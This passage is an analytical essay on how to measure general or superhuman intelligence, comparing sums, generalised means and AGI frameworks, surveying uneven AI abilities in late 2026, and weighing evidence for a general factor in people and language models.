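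The most ambitious argument is that an AI with uneven abilities could build the ones it lacks, as Brown expected of an AI that was good at programming. Yudkowsky revived this argument in November 2026, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

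The argument is weaker for abilities that are hard to test. A computer can check a proof or time a program, so a machine can practise these tasks millions of times and learn from each result. Nobody can check as easily whether advice to a grieving friend was good. M might therefore use its strength to become a better programmer long before it acquired any social judgement. Even if M could eventually become good at everything, a measure of present ability need not count new abilities until M has acquired them.

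### Tasks that need several abilities at once

Developing a drug is the opposite kind of task. It requires designing a molecule, writing the trial plan, persuading patients to take part and organising the manufacturing. Suppose M has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at the design, but only 20 per cent at the writing, 10 per cent at persuading patients and 20 per cent at the organising. If the stages are independent and all four have to succeed, M has about a 0.4 per cent chance of developing the drug. A machine with an 80 per cent chance at every stage would have about a 41 per cent chance.

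A perfect designer with M's other abilities would still have an overall chance of success of about 0.4 per cent. But raising M's chance with the patients from 10 to 20 per cent would double M's overall chance.

M could do better if it were able to notice failures and start again. It would then need about 250 attempts on average, which a fast machine might complete in an afternoon if the work were all on a computer. So speed can make up for unreliability where results are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and programming, but it can't do much for a clinical trial that takes three years.

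Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe similar workarounds in existing AI systems and call them "capability contortions". For example, a language model that can't store new long-term memories can instead keep everything relevant in its context window, the text it takes in at one time. This works for short jobs, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search engine, but that won't give it a memory of its own past work. The paper compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power.

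### From the average to the weakest score

There is a family of formulas, the generalised means, that covers every position between these two views. For scores *a*₁ to *aₙ*, with equal weights, the mean is

*G* = ((*a*₁^*p* + *a*₂^*p* + … + *aₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much compensation the mean allows. At *p* = 1 it is the ordinary arithmetic mean, which ranks minds exactly as a sum does. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. (Values above 1 allow even more compensation than Brown did, and very high ones give a mind almost the score of its best domain.)

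The table applies these means to the four example minds, and to a version of M whose mathematics score is a million.

| | Human A | Human B | Machine N | Machine M | M with mathematics at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100 | 102.5 | 130 | 262.5 | 250,012.5 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 95.3 | 130 | 44.7 | 251.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 100 | 87.4 | 130 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Minimum | 100 | 50 | 130 | 10 | 10 |

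N stays at 130 for every value of *p* because all its scores are the same. M is ahead of N when *p* is above about 0.54, and falls behind even Human A when *p* is below about 0.41. We can't determine which value of *p* to use from facts about the minds.

Under the geometric mean (*p* = 0), doubling one score makes up for halving another, so M could still overtake N by raising its mathematics score to about 71,400. When *p* is below 0, raising one score can lift the mean only up to a limit. M's harmonic mean, for example, can never exceed 20 unless M improves at something other than mathematics. A score of exactly zero makes the mean zero for any *p* of 0 or less, so Brown's SI with "no ability" in some domains requires a *p* above 0.

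How far strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another also depends on the scales. Moving the zero of one scale never affects a ranking by sums, but it can change a ranking by any of the other means. The geometric mean ranks minds in the same order as a sum of logarithms, so a tester can move from one view of compensation to another by replacing the scores with their logarithms.

We can check the strict rules against human cases. Human B, the inept genius, has a geometric mean close to A's, which seems about right, but only half of A's score under the minimum. The writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but earned a degree and published several books. A test with separate domains for vision and hearing would give her two zeros, and her minimum score of zero can't be a sensible measure of her intelligence. She could read by touch and follow speech with her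 fingers, so she could get most of what sight and hearing provide in other ways. A weakness matters much more when there is no substitute for the missing ability, and no value of *p* can express this, because the formula treats all domains alike.

### Grades, capped totals and profiles

Designers of recent tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have had to choose how much compensation to allow. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade performance and breadth separately. Their performance levels are:

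- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than all humans

"Skilled" means, for example, that a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A system is either narrow or general. To count as general at a given level, it has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence.

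In this scheme, strength in one domain does not make up for weakness in others. Once a machine beats every human at mathematics, further improvement there does not change its level, so M is a superhuman narrow AI whether it scores 1,000 or a million. But because a level requires a given performance on only "most" tasks, some weaknesses do not affect the grade. If the required share were 95 per cent, a machine that was superhuman at 95 per cent of tasks would get the same grade whether it was excellent or hopeless at the rest. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

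They placed the language models of September 2023 at the emerging level. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the 2025 update still doesn't count any system as a competent AGI. He also points out that using skilled adults as the comparison group matches how employers hire, because they choose specialists instead of people picked at random.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a total. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. Each domain is worth up to 10 points:

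| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This is Brown's area under the curve with a cap on each domain. The mathematics domain runs from arithmetic to calculus, and GPT-5 already has full marks, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to its score. The cap makes extreme compensation impossible, but full marks in nine domains can still hide a zero in the tenth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage still earns nine points towards general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues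 raise much the same problem. They describe a system that scores 90 per cent overall but has a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Their engine comparison is really an argument against adding up the scores at all.

One defence of the scheme is that it at least stops testers from leaving out a system's weak domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits it with fixing the domains in advance, so that no system can pass by doing well only on domains chosen to suit it.

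*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's newer framework, divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception and attention to social cognition. It proposes testing an AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks, then reporting the percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty. It does not combine these results into a total. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, had earlier developed a measure with Hutter that gives every agent a single number.

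Under this framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fall short of that standard. Half of them are below the median in any given faculty, and if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. Correlations between abilities would raise that share, but it would still be a minority. The framework also combines many tasks into one score for each faculty, so strength in one task can still make up for weakness in another. For example, GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing come entirely from recognising speech and having a good voice. It got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart.

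Some schemes still average across abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score, half of which comes from the mean of several reasoning abilities and half from sensory and motor skill. A machine that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 0.5, as would one with perfect coordination and no ability to reason.

### Another area under a curve

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one value of *p*. He calculates the generalised mean of a system's domain scores for every *p* from −1 to 1, plots the results, and takes the average height of the curve. This is again an area under a curve, but the horizontal axis now shows how strict the mean is, where Brown's showed the different abilities. Applied to the profiles from *A Definition of AGI*, it gives these percentages:

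| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point above the current figure. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article about the original scores, puts GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI, but on Fourati's measure it is less than a quarter of the way.

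The low score comes mostly from a single zero, for storing long-term memories. A true zero would make the mean zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage, its area would have been about 36 instead of 24. Fourati also imagines an otherwise identical successor that scores 30 per cent there. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, but the area more than doubles, to about 55. It seems right for a first usable memory to count for a lot, but wrong for more than a third of the gain to come from the first percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice in practice.

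Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with hard tests of reasoning. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on one of these, ARC-AGI-2, and both scores are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because the comparison depends on which test is chosen. GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 88.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge.

A second set of data, which has no zeros, shows the effect of compensation more clearly. Fourati collected scores for four models on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on his measure with 67 per cent, not far below its ordinary average of 72. The choice of mean matters more for two of the other models. GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58 against 57) but a lower harmonic mean (11 against 17). Much of the difference comes from a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored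 3.5 per cent and Claude 36.2. That weakness matters if the model is meant to operate a computer, but probably not if it is meant to help with chemistry homework.

### The uneven systems of late 2026

The leading systems are now much stronger in their best domains than GPT-5 was, but none has a profile as complete as GPT-5's. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original study's scores. The evidence for newer systems comes from separate results.

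AI is strongest in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October. The hypothesis was a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve a certain kind of logic problem.

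Even these achievements are lopsided. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that a true AGI wouldn't have needed him. On this view, Claude had the technical strength but relied on a person to judge where to apply it.

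Guidance of that kind is less likely to explain OpenAI's results of 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems, and that it produced results on 372 of them using roughly three hours of computing each. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372. No human has ever done anything comparable, yet the model produced no results on about nine in ten of the problems. Ability in mathematics is itself a total over many problems, so a mind can be far above every human on the total while failing to solve most of them.

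AI research is a more revealing case, because it requires many abilities and would let a system improve itself. Three sets of measurements from October and November show an uneven mixture:

- OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.
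- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.
- At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

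None of these results measures ability alone. Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had already worked, and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fall short of it too. Engineers may also steer an AI out of habit or because company rules require it, so the 88 per cent figure could overstate how often the AI needed help. Still, such explanations are unlikely to account for all three results.

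Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, notes that powerful models still make basic mistakes on simple tasks, a pattern researchers call "jagged intelligence".

Different rules give very different verdicts on a system like this:

| Rule | What superhuman mathematics contributes | Is the system superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's sum | as many points as the scale allows | yes, if the mathematics score is high enough |
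| Geometric mean | a steeply discounted amount | only with an enormous mathematics score and no zeros |
| Harmonic mean or minimum | almost nothing while other scores are low | no, if any important ability is near or below the human level |
| Morris and colleagues | the top level, for mathematics only | no, unless it also beats all humans at most other tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | at most 10 points out of 100 | the total can't say, because it stops at the level of a well-educated adult |
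| Burnell and colleagues | a high percentile in the faculties that mathematics uses | no overall verdict, but any weak faculty stays visible |

The systems of late 2026 could count as superintelligent for their mathematics only under rules that let strength in one domain make up for a lot of weakness in others. Bostrom's definition is stricter because it requires superiority in practically every field.

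Brown's purpose, predicting the speed of technological progress, gives a reason to prefer a strict rule. When a job has several successive stages, a worker's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds at each stage, weighted by how long each stage used to take. Suppose research has four stages that each take people a quarter of the time, and a machine does one of them a thousand times faster. The whole job then goes only a third faster, because the other three stages take as long as before. Consistent with this, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated, but that there is no significant acceleration from end to end.

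The slow stages may speed up. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's progress. In this process, AI helps scientists design and train its successors. If AI sped up two of the four stages a thousandfold, research would go twice as fast. Speeding up three stages that much would make research four times as fast, and speeding up all four would make it a thousand times as fast.

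## Do abilities rise and fall together?

Weights matter because a mind that leads in one domain may trail in another. If minds ranked in the same order in every domain, any positive weights Brown chose would produce that same order overall. Real abilities are only partly correlated, so how much a poor choice of weights can distort the ranking depends on how strong the correlation is.

### When the choice of weights hardly matters

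Suppose two testers measure a large population in mathematics, language, social judgement and planning. One gives mathematics 40 per cent of the weight and the other three domains 20 per cent each. The second tester gives the 40 per cent to social judgement instead. If every ability varies equally and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the testers' totals have a correlation of

ρ = (0.24 + 0.76*r*) / (0.28 + 0.72*r*)

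The 0.24 is the sum, across domains, of the products of the two testers' weights, and the 0.28 is the sum of the squares of one tester's weights. If the scores also follow bell curves, the testers disagree about the order of two randomly chosen minds with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The table gives this probability for these testers and for a pair with stronger preferences, who each put 70 per cent of the weight on their favourite domain and 10 per cent on each of the others.

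| Correlation between abilities | Disagreement, 40 per cent on the favourite | Disagreement, 70 per cent on the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% of pairs | 40% of pairs |
| 0.5 | 8% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the moderate testers disagree about only one pair of minds in twenty, mostly pairs that are nearly tied, so a single number loses little information about such a population.

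Among the four example minds, by contrast, scores in mathematics and language have a correlation of −0.96, because M is far ahead in one and far behind in the other. That is why M could drop from first place to third when a tester changed the list of domains.

### The general factor in people

On the day Brown posted, Finney asked whether people who are better at memorising lists also tend to be better at logical deduction. He had the impression that most studies found a general factor, *g*. The question had become tied up with arguments about heredity and race, and he thought the political stakes alone might explain why it remained controversial. Brown replied that *g* probably exists. He guessed that it reflected raw processing power, memory, or "some meta-skill" that helps people form new skills.

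Finney's impression was accurate. Since Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50 and say the general factor explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance (how much scores differ from person to person). Other reviews put that share at 40 to 60 per cent.

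The choice of tests also has little effect on the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95. Two psychologists who disagreed about which abilities to test would therefore rank people's general ability almost identically.

*The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* reports that Spearman gave each test a specific factor alongside the general one because he noticed that the correlations were often not strong. These specific factors mean that a person's scores can be quite uneven. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on one will average only one above the mean on the other, and about one in eight of them will score below the mean on it. On ten Wechsler-style subtests with the same correlation,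 a typical person's best and worst scores are about 6.5 points apart, which is more than two standard deviations. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with Brown's inept genius.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

The simplest explanation is a common cause, a single thing that differs between people and affects their performance on every test. Spearman spoke of "mental energy", and later psychologists proposed processing speed, efficient neurons or a particular network in the brain. All of Brown's guesses were of this type. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls such a factor "reflective" and contrasts it with a "formative" one, which is a consequence of test performance. Brown's total is formative, because it exists only once somebody has added up the scores.

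Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* summarises his model, in which the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent bonds, each test uses half of them, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds used. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 bonds, which gives a correlation of 0.5. But with ten tests, only about one bond would contribute to all ten.

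We can't distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's using correlations alone. If two tests use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds, their expected correlation in Thomson's model is √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. In Spearman's model, the correlation is also a product of one number for each test, its loading.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives the example of language, which helps children to think, while thinking helps them to learn language. The model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

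d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

- *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, and *aᵢ* is how fast it grows.
- *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach without help.
- *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities.

Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it, or *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. Suppose a child's limits are 10 for vocabulary and 4 for reasoning, and each ability adds a quarter of its own level to the other. The child ends up at 11.7 and 6.9, so the stronger ability has raised the weaker one. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and independently, the final levels have a correlation of 0.47, even though the two abilities had no common factor at the start.

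Mutualism predicts that people who are better at one ability will improve more at others, which researchers can test by following people over time. Rogier Kievit and colleagues did so in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. They report that people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a single general factor did, and better than investment theory, on which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. It also includes a simulation showing that if one of the other accounts had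 been true, data of this kind would almost certainly have favoured it.

This is good evidence that abilities help each other, but both studies followed only vocabulary and reasoning, and neither tested Thomson's model. The accounts are also compatible. A child could have an efficient brain, use the same mental processes for many tasks, and learn to reason by reading.

### Why other minds need not follow the human pattern

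The general factor describes differences among people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so it may not apply to machines. Arm length and leg length also correlate among people, but a crane can have a long arm without having legs.

Each account implies a way for an engineer to break the pattern. If processing power is the common cause, a machine could have a separate processor for each skill, some fast and some slow. If the correlations come from shared bonds, building the skills from modules with no parts in common would remove them. And some skills don't help others to grow, just as a pocket calculator's ability to do arithmetic doesn't help it learn words. Finney's person with pencil and paper breaks the pattern without any engineering, because they can score enormously higher at remembering digits without reasoning any better.

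Researchers have found general factors in other species, including mice, dogs, orangutans and deer, which suggests that the pattern isn't unique to humans. But all of these animals are mammals, with brains that evolved from a common ancestor's, so language models are a more demanding test.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest. Two early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant general factor, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading. Scores on their tests had an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. The *ADELE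 technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to test batteries that cover too few kinds of ability.

Later studies have mostly found a dominant factor too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard of leading models and counted each model separately at each reasoning setting.

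| | Test-takers | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | principal components | 79% of all variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, while factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each test. Kearns's 72 per cent is a share of the variance that remains after that exclusion.

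Two further analyses give lower figures than Zhu's. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance and that up to two more were worth keeping. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance. The analyst had to fill many gaps in that data with estimates.

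### Size, release date and duplicate models

A sample of people aged 3 to 30 would show a strong correlation between shoe size and vocabulary, because both increase with age. A sample of language models has a similar problem, because larger and newer models are better at almost everything.

Three studies have tried to remove this effect. When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, close to the human figure. When Krakauer removed the improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu's adjustment for release date lowered the largest factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but with so few models the true effect could be anything from a small rise to a drop of 33 points. Size and date explain part of the pattern, but a large general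 factor remains in all three studies.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size. When he built size into the statistical model and put the scores on a logistic scale, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But changing the scale without including size produced nearly the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and the number of large factors depends partly on how one scores the tests.

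Size may also be a cause of general ability, so adjusting for it could remove part of what we want to measure. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains among small models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and separated a general factor from the skills specific to each benchmark. Larger models reliably did better on the general factor, but size made little difference to most of the specific skills. This fits Brown's guess about processing power, since a larger model usually does more computation for every word.

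Another worry is that many entries on public leaderboards are slight modifications of the same few base models, so they aren't independent data points. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores or names. Their results for the final 591 were very similar to those for less strictly filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the proportion of shared variance explained by the largest factor rose to 90 per cent.

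Duplicate models evidently don't create the general factor. But the remaining models still aren't independent, because nearly all are transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on overlapping text from the internet. They therefore provide hundreds of cases for a claim about language models, but something closer to a single case for a claim about minds in general.

### Overlapping tests and shared effort

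Some of the correlation comes from tests that measure nearly the same thing. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, and no test covered spatial ability. Epoch AI compared benchmarks from four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. Overlap makes some difference, but if it were the main explanation, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

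Krakauer argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After removing it from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that being better at one thing comes at the expense of another. But most of this negative correlation results from removing the factor. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and advanced science remain positively correlated, as do school arithmetic and programming.

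He also reports that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise. It explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the next six months. Each group had only seven models, too few to establish a trend.

One explanation for abilities rising together is that developers work on all of them at once, and this explanation matters most for predicting future systems. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all.

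Epoch AI's second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks such as operating a computer, but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the post covers models only up to late 2025.

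A benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for could be more informative. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Such a skill is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

### Comparing people with machines

The correlations are a fairly good justification for ranking existing language models by a single number. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one benchmark and predicting them from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 per cent, but the three factors did worse than the average with some prediction methods.

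The number is less dependable at the very top of the list, where a superintelligence would be. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted them, the new order correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1 per cent did.

Brown wanted to compare machines with people, and for that purpose it isn't enough that abilities correlate within each group. Here are three imaginary people and three imaginary AI models:

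| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Vision | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Scores in mathematics and vision have a correlation of 1 among the people and also among the models, but −0.71 among all six together. The weights don't affect the order within either group, but they determine which group scores higher. The best model beats the best person 26 to 22 if mathematics counts double, and the best person wins by the same score if vision counts double.

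Real people and models differ in this way. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor across 156 models, then gave a smaller group three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers described the same information in words.

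The correlations support a modest forecast that a larger transformer with more training of the usual kind will improve at most things together. They provide little evidence about a mind of a new design. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best go players, could only play go, and a sample with many such programs would have a much weaker general factor. If the contingent view is right, even language models have broad abilities only because their developers keep funding work on them. Brown's self-improving AI would decide for itself which abilities to work on, and it might have no reason to keep them at similar levels.
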